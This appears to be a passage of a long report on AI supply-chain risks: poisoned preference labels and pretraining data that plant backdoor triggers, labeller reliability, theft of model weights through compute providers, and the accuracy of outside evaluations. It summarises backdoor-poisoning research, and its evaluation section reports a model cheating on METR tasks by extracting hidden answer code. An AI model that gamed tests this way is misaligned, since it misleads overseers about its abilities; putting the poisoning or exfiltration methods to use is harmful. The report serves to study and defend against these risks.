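Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated such a labeller using Anthropic's published preference data. Corrupting 0.5% of the labels reduced the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer of two answers from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Its accuracy without the trigger did not change. Passing the backdoor on to the final model required corrupting about 5% of the labels, or 3% when the attack covered a single harmful topic.

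Corrupting 5% of the labels would take two people in a team of 40 who share the work equally. In a workforce of 2,000, it would take 100 people, or one person at the labelling firm who can edit the files before delivery. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the lab used the same prompts to train the reward model and the final model. Their models had at most 13 billion parameters (weights). Later results differ on how many labels an attacker must corrupt. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) reviews a 2025 proof that an attacker who adds false comparisons may need a great many of them, and a 2026 attack that flips only a small, carefully chosen set.

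Pretraining data and written examples seem more fragile than preference data. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest experiment of this kind (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents to the training data. At every size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish when given the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest models, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Most people had expected larger models to need proportionally more corrupted text, because they are trained on far more clean text.

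The number of bad examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning, the stage at which a lab trains a model on written examples of good answers. Labelling firms' contractors often write these examples. Souly and colleagues found that increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 did little to protect the model. *SilentCall* (2026) found the same pattern with a higher threshold. In 161 training runs on one small model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 corrupted examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, and most attempts succeeded only with about 1,000 or more. The figure of 250 is thus specific to one simple behaviour. Even so, a lab that discovers a bad batch should not assume that mixing it with more good data will make it safe.

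Producing gibberish is also a mild harm, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor would survive realistic post-training. A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a more dangerous backdoor can survive it. They corrupted only the pretraining data of three small models, then trained each model on clean data to operate a computer. When the trigger appeared, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran a command of the attacker's choosing at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts, and the smallest did so on 13%. Standard tests of ability showed no sign of the backdoor.

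That result required corrupting 0.1% of the text, or about 100 million tokens, whereas the 250 documents in the earlier experiment came to about 420,000 tokens. Some attacks still worked when only 0.0005% of the text was corrupted, though far less reliably. All of these researchers attacked their own models, which were much smaller than frontier models. Attacks succeeded more often on larger models across the range that Hu and colleagues tested, but nobody has published a test of whether that continues at the frontier.

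### Pay, instructions and strain

Most bad labels probably come from people who mean no harm but work under conditions that make good judgement difficult. In the best-known case, TIME reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya at the outsourcing firm Sama had earned less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for a filter that OpenAI was building, and that some described lasting distress. The report covered the workers' treatment and did not measure their accuracy. But a worker who dreads the next passage has a reason to skim it, and if a whole team does so, the errors will cluster in the most dangerous material.

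Strain can also shift many people's judgement in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that changes in labellers' state produce a distinct pattern of correlated errors that a reward model can learn, and proposes an audit to detect them. A few tired labellers add random error, but if a long shift leaves everyone inclined to approve the shorter answer, the reward model will learn to prefer short answers.

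Low pay is one cause of haste, particularly when workers earn a fixed sum per item, but not the only one. Xu and Malkin paid about $15 an hour on both websites and still found a tenfold difference in suspected chatbot use. At the expensive end of the market, Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups for investors, reports that the labelling firm Mercor paid its experts an average of $85 an hour in October 2025. Mercor checks applicants' identity and background, and an AI agent interviews them for 20 minutes, with up to three retakes. These checks help establish who applicants are and what they know, but cannot show whether they will still read carefully after many pairs of answers.

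Flawed instructions can do as much harm as hasty labelling, because every labeller follows the same ones. OpenAI told the InstructGPT contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished model. Ouyang and colleagues explained that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about, and that they had left for later work the difficult question of when a model should refuse. A labeller who followed the training instructions perfectly could therefore still reward a harmful answer.

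Turnover makes it harder to keep a common standard, since new labellers have to learn what the instructions mean in awkward cases. Discussion greatly improves agreement. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, found that the company's own researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. But agreement is an imperfect goal, because people can talk each other into a shared bias.

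A lab can also lose a trained workforce all at once. Contrary Research reports that OpenAI and Google ended their relationships with Scale AI after Meta, a direct competitor, bought 49% of it in June 2025. If a lab changes vendor abruptly, its labels may change too, even if both vendors are competent.

Outsiders can check little of this. Stanford CRFM found that Anthropic's contract requires crowd-work vendors to meet minimum wellbeing standards, but that the company had not disclosed the workers' pay or instructions.

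### Keeping labels reliable

Labellers need to read every answer in full, follow the instructions, and say when they cannot decide. The software should make that last step easy. Christiano and colleagues let contractors mark two clips as equally good or impossible to compare, and left the pairs marked impossible to compare out of the data. Labellers also need to disclose when they have used a chatbot, which they are more likely to do if they will still be paid. In the 2023 Prolific experiment, only 11 of the 31 people who showed the most reliable signs of chatbot use admitted to it.

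The labelling firm has to verify who is working, train them, limit their time on disturbing material, and pay for accuracy rather than speed. It also has to tell the lab when it subcontracts work or discovers a lapse. It should avoid giving one person control of a whole example. In the data Rando and Tramèr used, whoever wrote a prompt also ranked the answers to it. They note that splitting the two jobs between people could make an attack harder.

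The lab can then check the work in several ways. The simplest is overlap, in which several people label the same pair without seeing each other's choices. If three labellers each have an independent 15% chance of error, their majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with OpenAI's researchers from 72% to 77%. Fully independent errors would have raised it to about 81%, so the labellers evidently tended to go wrong on the same pairs. Dropping the workers who agreed least with the researchers did not help.

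Overlap is less effective against sabotage, because honest labellers also disagree with each other. Suppose a labeller corrupts 200 of 2,000 choices, and a colleague repeats a random 10% of the 2,000. At the InstructGPT team's rate of agreement, an honest labeller would have about 55 disagreements in the 200 repeats, give or take about six. The saboteur would have up to 69. In a workforce of several hundred, a few honest labellers would have that many by chance. Reading the disputed pairs is more informative than counting them, since a preference for a plainly harmful answer is hard to explain as taste.

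Hidden test items are pairs with a known right answer that the lab mixes in with ordinary work. They expose carelessness and catch some chatbot users. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of suspected users passed a reading-comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others. Test items can also reveal shared bias, which overlap cannot, because they compare labellers with the right answer instead of with each other. A lab could include pairs in which the pleasing answer is plainly wrong and count how often labellers choose it. With about 400 responses, the lab could estimate that share to within four percentage points, which is precise enough to warn it that the share was nearing a threshold such as one sixth. Test items will not catch a saboteur who answers them honestly and corrupts only examples of their own.

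Provenance records show who made each label, when, through which firm and subcontractor, under which version of the instructions, and with what tools. If the records are good, a lab that discovers a fault can remove the affected batch and retrain the reward model, rather than discarding all the labels or accepting the error. Records also let a lab trace a problem in a model's behaviour back to its source. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) tests a technique that estimates how much each label contributed to a reward model's behaviour, and uses it to find labels that favoured long or flattering answers.

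Drift checks repeat the same test items over time, especially after a change of vendor, instructions or staff. Because the items stay the same, a new preference for longer or more agreeable answers shows a change in the labellers. The lab should also run the items through its reward model and any AI judge that does some of the labelling, because either may have learned a bias from labels that the lab has since corrected.

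## 2023 to 2026: compute providers and the protection of model weights

A careless compute provider can let someone steal a finished model, because the weights are on its machines whenever the model trains or answers a question. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why the weights are the best thing to steal. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but a thief with the weights could run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Apart from chips, the thief would need only the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

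Powerful models had leaked before RAND's report. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French lab Mistral blamed an employee of an early-access customer for leaking one of its models. In both cases the lab had given copies to outsiders, so the leak did not require a break-in at a data centre.

### Who runs the machines

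A lab usually signs a contract with one company, but several others can touch the equipment.

| Outsider | What it does | What it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Own servers and write the software that shares them among customers | Anything on a server, unless the design locks out their own administrators |
| Specialist hosts, such as CoreWeave | Rent out GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations | The same |
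| Data-centre landlords | Provide the building, power, cooling, locks and guards | The machines themselves, by hand |
| Hardware makers | Design and assemble chips and servers, and write their built-in software | Whatever runs on the machine, through a flaw or an altered part |
| Maintenance firms | Replace failed drives, chips and cables | The machines they open and the drives they take away |

Some of these outsiders are fourth parties, meaning suppliers to a lab's suppliers. CoreWeave, for example, rents computing power to OpenAI and leases data-centre space from landlords such as Core Scientific. A lab in that position depends on locks and guards that it did not choose and may have no right to inspect. Anthropic has begun to lease whole sites directly, which shortens the supply chain, but its partners will still manage the buildings.

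The three big cloud companies also develop their own AI models, so an executive at one of them could have a commercial motive to look at a customer's weights.

### What a provider must do reliably

A compute provider's most basic duty is to prevent customers from reading one another's memory, files or network traffic, because cloud servers often run programs for several customers at once.

A provider also has to control its own people. It should admit staff to its data centres only when they have a current reason to enter, and give administrators temporary, recorded access to particular machines instead of permanent access to all of them. Vetting matters, but it cannot catch someone who becomes dishonest after being hired. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who worked on software for the company's AI data centres, began copying confidential files to a personal account in 2022, about three years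 after he joined. Prosecutors said a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office to make it look as though he was there while he was in China. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The files described Google's chips and systems, not a customer's weights, but the case shows that a trusted employee of a compute provider can take valuable material for months.

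Labs have begun to treat their own recruitment as a security risk. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that it expects people to keep applying for jobs under false identities, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets staff strictly and monitors for insider risk. Its compute providers need equally good checks on anyone who can reach the machines it uses, including cleaners and repair crews employed by other companies.

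Firmware, the software built into hardware, needs separate attention because it starts before the operating system and can survive a complete reinstallation. Most servers contain a small management computer that lets the provider repair them remotely. In 2019, the security firm Eclypsium rented a server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the management computer's firmware, returned the server, then rented it again and found the change still there. An attacker could have left spying software for the next customer in the same way. IBM responded by reinstalling this firmware between customers. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting a flaw in management software that several large server makers use.

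Providers also have to destroy old storage. The bank Morgan Stanley hired a moving company with no experience of destroying data to dispose of equipment from closed data centres. Some of the devices were later sold online with customers' data still on them, and the bank paid a $35 million penalty in 2022. A lab can protect itself by encrypting every drive and keeping the keys elsewhere, so that nobody can read a drive that isn't destroyed properly.

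Availability is mainly a commercial concern, but it can also affect safety. A lab might run its model with one provider and the software that monitors for misuse with another. If the second provider fails, the model can keep answering requests without monitoring, unless the lab has designed the system to stop.

Finally, a provider must keep logs, notice intruders and tell its customers quickly. Microsoft failed at this in 2023, when it learned from a customer that one of its most sensitive secrets had been stolen.

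### The stolen Microsoft key

When someone logs in to a cloud service, the service issues a token, a digital pass that other parts of the system accept instead of a password. The provider signs each token with a secret key, so anyone who steals the key can make tokens that look genuine.

A hacking group linked to China obtained one of these keys and used it in May and June 2023 to read email hosted by Microsoft. It entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

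The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, reported in April 2024 that the stolen Microsoft key dated from 2016 and should no longer have worked. Microsoft had replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after the process caused a major outage. It had no alert for keys that were too old. The key was also meant only for personal accounts, but a separate flaw made Microsoft's systems accept it for organisations' email. Automatic replacement would have made the stolen key useless, and checking the account type properly would have prevented its use on government mailboxes.

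The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid extra for detailed logs and had written its own alert for unusual access to email. Customers with cheaper subscriptions did not have those logs. Microsoft later made them available to more customers at no extra cost.

The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It noted that other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft had publicly suggested that the key leaked through a file saved after a software crash, but it had no evidence of this and still did not know how the thieves got the key. The board also criticised the company for leaving this inaccurate explanation uncorrected for months.

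Investigators reported the theft of email, not model weights. Wiz, a cloud-security firm, argued that the key could also have opened some other Microsoft services, but Microsoft dismissed much of that analysis as speculative. The case still matters to labs because the victims could not have prevented the theft by protecting their own passwords better. Even if a lab requires two employees to approve every use of its weights, a forged credential that the provider's system accepts may bypass that requirement.

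Microsoft had another serious breach within months. Russian intelligence guessed the password of an old test account that lacked two-factor authentication, read the email of senior Microsoft executives, and later accessed some of the company's source code. Microsoft found no sign that the intruders had compromised the systems it runs for customers.

The US government has since lost a way of learning from such cases. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone networks.

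### RAND's five security levels

RAND published its report on weight theft in May 2024, shortly after the board's findings. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, labs and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Many of these involve a provider or its suppliers, including devices hidden in a building, tampering with equipment, bribery, and attacks on vendors that hold useful information. The list also includes an armed break-in. It leaves out poisoned training data because RAND studied only theft.

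RAND then defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough limit of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading national agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
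| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable agencies | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each method. It used the ratings to assign each protection to the lowest level at which attackers have a realistic chance of using the method it blocks. Eight of the 38 methods were probably infeasible for attackers up to the SL3 class but feasible for national agencies.

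These scores describe a single operation, but an attacker can try more than once. An attacker who made twenty independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

RAND wrote its security levels for labs, but they also apply in effect to the compute providers that host model weights. A thief can target the least protected copy, so a lab cannot reach a level that its provider fails to meet.

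At SL3, a lab keeps its weights in a few closely monitored places, gives few people access to them, and lets programs use them without copying them. Its provider has to guard the data halls, restrict and record its administrators' access, and look for misconduct among its staff. Anthropic's October 2024 plans, which remain in the public history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026), already included some of these measures. The company intended to end permanent high-level access to weights, audit its cloud settings, search its premises for listening devices, and plant fake weights as bait for intruders. Most of the planned measures cover Anthropic's own accounts, staff and offices, so they do little about a dishonest technician in a provider's building.

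The attacker assumed at SL4 knows of security flaws that nobody else has found, has agents who can take jobs at a supplier, and has time to tamper with equipment before delivery. A provider would need to know where its hardware came from, inspect it for tampering, keep the weights encrypted even while the chips are using them, and strictly limit connections to the outside world.

SL5 requires facilities that do not yet exist at the necessary scale. RAND judged that this level was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. It recommended completely isolated networks for training and research, physical limits on how much data can leave, and new hardware that would run models without releasing the weights. An ordinary commercial cloud, with many customers and constant remote maintenance, could hardly meet those conditions.

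Anthropic already limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems. Copying a two-terabyte model over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours, which could pass unnoticed overnight. At ten megabits per second, it would take more than 18 days. But a busy model also has to send answers to customers, and a service that produced a million tokens per second, at roughly four bytes each, would send out as much data as the whole model contains in less than six days. The limit is therefore most useful on connections that carry no customer traffic, and the lab still has to check that the data leaving through the others really is text.

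The levels are based on expert judgement, not a count of thefts. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about physical attacks, supply chains and spies, which are the methods that matter most for providers. They also agreed less about national agencies than about weaker attackers. RAND thought its estimates might well be too low, because many state operations stay secret and such intruders often go undetected for years.

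### Flaws in shared GPU software

While RAND was identifying ways to steal weights, researchers were finding flaws in the barriers between cloud customers. In early 2024, the security company Wiz showed that a malicious model uploaded to Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing and running AI models, could have given an attacker access to other customers' private models. Wiz found a similar problem at Replicate, another company that runs models for its customers. Both companies fixed the flaws after Wiz reported them.

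A more widespread problem came from Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. Many providers run each customer's program in a container, a package that holds the program and the files it needs. Containers on the same server share the core of one operating system, and Nvidia's Container Toolkit lets them use the GPUs. In September 2024, Nvidia fixed a flaw in the toolkit, also discovered by Wiz, that let a malicious container reach the server's files and then take control of the server. If the server was shared, the attacker could then have read other customers' data. Wiz estimated that about a third of cloud environments had the vulnerable software.

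The repair was incomplete, and Nvidia had to issue another in February 2025. In July 2025, it disclosed a different flaw in the same toolkit with a similar effect, which Wiz said put 37% of cloud environments at risk. Researchers found all of these flaws, and their reports described no theft.

A single mistake by Nvidia had exposed competing providers that share no buildings or staff. A lab that spread its work across several of them would have had the same vulnerability at each one. Updating quickly helps only after someone has found the flaw. Wiz advised providers not to rely on containers alone and to run each customer's work in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so that an intruder would have to break through a second barrier.

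The danger is probably smaller for a frontier lab's largest training runs, since a lab that rents whole clusters does not share its servers with other customers. It is greater for smaller jobs on shared machines, such as testing a new model or customising one for a single client, and those jobs can use the same valuable weights.

### Encrypting weights while they are in use

Providers routinely encrypt files on drives and in transit. But a chip normally has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, and an administrator who controls the server could then copy them.

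Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by running the customer's program in an area of memory that the processor keeps encrypted, with keys that even the server's owner cannot read. Before sending the key that unlocks the weights, the lab's software requests an attestation from the chip, which is a signed statement of what hardware and software is running. If anything has changed, the lab withholds the key. Nvidia added a version of this protection to its AI chips with the H100 generation, and RAND recommended that labs adopt it.

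Amazon achieves a similar effect with a different design. It says its Nitro servers give employees no way to log in and read a customer's data, even for maintenance. NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed the design and found no gap that would undermine this claim. The review is good evidence that the design protects against a dishonest administrator who tries to log in, but weaker evidence that it protects against someone who can physically open the server.

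Physical access remains the main weakness. In October 2025, researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that used a device costing less than $1,000 to watch data moving between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered secret keys from protected areas on current Intel and AMD processors. With those keys they could forge attestations, including ones that made a system falsely appear to have Nvidia's protection. Such a forgery could lead a lab to send its weights to an unprotected machine. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against this kind of physical tampering.

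An attacker would still have to install the device without anyone noticing, and a large model is normally spread over many chips. Cameras, locked racks and random inspections therefore remain important even if the encryption is good. Confidential computing also depends on the honesty and competence of the chip maker, and it cannot protect the weights if the lab's own approved program has a flaw that releases them.

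### Whether a provider's staff count as insiders

These technical limits lay behind a dispute in late 2025 about Anthropic's promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. For its more dangerous models, the company promised to meet its own AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which is different from RAND's SL3.

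The ASL-3 standard was meant to make Anthropic highly protected against most attackers, including criminals, corporate spies and its own employees. Version 2.2, dated May 14, 2025, narrowed that goal. According to Anthropic, the earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", whereas the new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 standard.

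Critics argued that "insider" in the policy meant an Anthropic employee and did not include a cloud company's staff. The policy listed internal employees as a separate group and dealt with cloud companies elsewhere, under rules for vendors and for models running in a partner's environment. On that reading, Anthropic had promised protection against a corporate spy at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The critics doubted that it could deliver this, because executives at those companies could arrange for a skilled team to spend time with the machines. They therefore thought Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy.

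An Anthropic employee defended a broader reading. The footnote defined a sophisticated insider as someone who had "persistent access" to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. That could include people at a partner company, and the policy's promise would then exclude them. The critics replied that it might exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers would have expected 50 to 100.

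The employee then narrowed the definition to people with authorised access to the weights, and doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had it. The promise still covered partner staff who could reach the machines but lacked that authorisation, and the employee had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against them. The employee did not claim to know every detail of how Anthropic had checked its partners' security.

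The critics had the better argument about the wording, since few readers would take "internal employees" to include a rival's data-centre manager. Whether Anthropic broke its promise is harder to judge. Defenders of the cloud companies cited Amazon's Nitro design and pointed out that someone standing beside a server cannot necessarily read its memory. The critics answered that people with free physical access to hardware have often defeated its protections, and TEE.fail supports them. But it does not show that anyone could carry out such an attack unnoticed in a guarded data hall. Only an independent test at the actual sites could settle this, and neither side produced one.

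Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by May 26. It now publishes regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models and how well it controls them. The August 2026 report again excluded sophisticated insiders from its scope. If that term covers a compute provider's staff, Anthropic does not claim to be secure against them; otherwise, its protection depends on controls that mostly belong to the provider. A clear policy would name providers' staff and state which case applies.

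### The December 2026 ratings

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below the third of RAND's five levels. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and adds that Reuters could not verify it.

Retellings of the story differ on how bad the result was. The summary of Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both labs below a "required" Level 3, while the article itself puts them at or below that level. "Required" is misleading because RAND's levels are not legal requirements. The harsher version may come from Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies and told the newspaper that they are "not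 even fully at Rand SL-3". This is her own assessment, but it is compatible with the reported rating.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The complaint is reasonable, because an outside reviewer could miss a strong control as easily as a hidden weakness. The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 may therefore mean little.

But the objection does not help Anthropic much on the larger question of whether a determined government could steal its weights. Faisal reports that the company's August Risk Report described its security as not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and excluded state attackers who combine previously unknown flaws. Anthropic added that no other frontier developer met that standard. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a separate analysis, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which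 is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders but not states.

The reported rating gives each lab a single grade for protection against both physical and digital theft. The security of the companies that host the weights should therefore affect the grade, but it doesn't show whether the weakest point is the lab's office network or a provider's data center. A useful review would grade each place that holds a copy of the weights and report the lowest grade.

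Moving up a level would be expensive. Rosen told the newspaper that the labs would have to cut their systems off from outside networks, tighten control of their supply chains and let fewer employees see sensitive information, which could slow their research. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk that put most labs at SL2 or SL3, estimated that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development. A lab that paid for this alone would fall behind its competitors, and the public would get much of the benefit.

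For that reason, both Rosen and Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, want the government to do more. Neuberger thinks the labs could do much more and that the law should require it. Rosen wants agencies to share classified threat assessments and expertise, because a company cannot easily defend itself against methods that only governments know about. Cloud companies and landlords would need the same help, because their guards and technicians are closest to the machines.

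## 2024 to 2026: evaluation contractors and the accuracy of their results

Labs need to know what a model can do to decide how well to guard its weights and which safeguards it needs at release. They test this themselves but also bring in outside evaluators, partly because a company can easily fool itself about its own product. Evaluators must keep the model contained during a test, but their results can be wrong even when they do.

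### From a test result to a release decision

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work for outsiders. Some evaluators use their own methods to test a model for a particular danger, such as hacking ability. Others review the lab's methods, which suits experiments that are too costly to repeat. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible and asked outsiders to criticise its methods. A third group, subject experts, tries its own scenarios on a version of the model that answers any request and judges how much the model would help a novice.

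A result matters most when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI announced that early results were too strong to rule this level out, and it stepped up testing of its safeguards.

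*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult class.

### Access, time and test software

A tester has to switch a model's safeguards off to learn what a thief could do with stolen weights, and leave them on to learn what an ordinary customer could do. OpenAI says its evaluators for hacking and biology tested GPT-5 both ways.

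A test result may also understate what the released model can do if the lab keeps training the model after the test. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports on a simulated attack called The Last Ones, built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). An early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one in 6 of 10. Two equally capable versions would differ that much by chance roughly a quarter of the time, but the newer version also broke into a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had breached.

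Too little time has the same effect. In AISI's hardest test, GPT-6 Astra's median successful attempt took 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped each attempt after a day, at least six of the 11 successful runs would have failed. In its earlier work on The Last Ones, AISI plotted each model's progress against the amount of text it had processed, up to 100 million tokens, so readers could see how far each model would have got with fewer tokens.

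Results also depend on the harness, the software that gives the model its task and tools. EconoTimes (2026) describes an extreme case from ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle benchmark. The organisation that runs the benchmark measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter for the provider's system. Both scores are real, but the higher one is usually more relevant to a safety decision, because a determined attacker will look for the best setup.

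A test with loopholes can make a model look more capable than it is. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how many hours skilled humans need for the software tasks it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness, in one case by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

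| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it relied partly on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that such abilities were also getting harder to measure.

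### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of hard, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote them. The problems had to stay secret because a model that has seen the answers in training can repeat them without being able to solve the problems. Epoch had contributors sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email.

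On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public only then, when Epoch thanked the company in an updated version of its paper. Epoch did not yet explain what OpenAI had received in return. Many contributors had not known that an AI company was paying for their work.

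In January 2025, after public criticism, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reported that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. OpenAI had 250 of the problems with their solutions and would receive the other 50 without solutions. Epoch could publish results for any company's model but could not share the problems without OpenAI's written permission.

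The contract also required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before revealing the company's involvement. Epoch asked before the November launch and received permission ahead of the o3 announcement. But it could always have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and it admitted it should have done so systematically. It promised that future contributors would know about funding and data access before they took part.

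Epoch's staff said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the FrontierMath problems. Critics replied that a lab can benefit from a secret test without training on it, by running many experimental models through it and keeping the changes that raise the score. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath to guide o3's development, but outsiders could not check either assurance. Epoch's lead mathematician believed that the o3 score was genuine, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on a held-out set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, and that set was still unfinished.

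A held-out set lets an evaluator compare a model's score on problems its developer has seen with its score on the rest. With only 50 held-out problems, the comparison can detect only large differences. If a model scores about 25%, its scores on the 50 held-out problems and the other 250 would have to differ by more than roughly 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Withholding only the solutions is weaker than withholding the problems, because a lab that has the problems could hire mathematicians to solve them.

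Epoch kept tighter control of part of Tier 4, a later group of 48 research-level problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* states that OpenAI has 28 of the problems with their solutions, while Epoch holds back the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved at least once five of the held-out problems (25%) and three of those OpenAI had (11%). The numbers are too small to rule out a modest unfair advantage, but memorised answers would have produced a higher score on the problems OpenAI had.

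Many of FrontierMath's problems also contained errors, a bigger fault that was unrelated to its funding. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch reviewed the problems with the help of AI in 2026 and addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch had found a few errors before. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a public sample problem that was misstated, though several models had correctly answered the question as written.

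A wrong answer key usually lowers scores, because it marks correct answers as wrong. If a third of the keys are wrong, a model that can solve everything scores 67%, and one that can solve 30% scores about 20%. The scores fall in proportion, so the ranking stays the same. Consistent with this, Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) notes that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly intact. Such errors do little harm when comparing models, but in a test of dangerous abilities they could leave a model's score below a threshold that its real ability exceeds.

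Epoch now discloses OpenAI's support on the benchmark's web page. It also lists a large grant from outside the labs, $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

### The setup error in Zero Energy

In 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. OpenAI published the model's system card on November 17.

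GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. If its true success rate under these conditions were below 78%, it would do so less than 5% of the time. But repeating a test does not correct a mistake that affects every run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold.

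This error inflates the result. The test cannot show whether the models could have entered the network from outside, but it is still strong evidence of what they can do once inside. AISI says the results should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling", which is fair only for an attacker who already has a foothold in the network.

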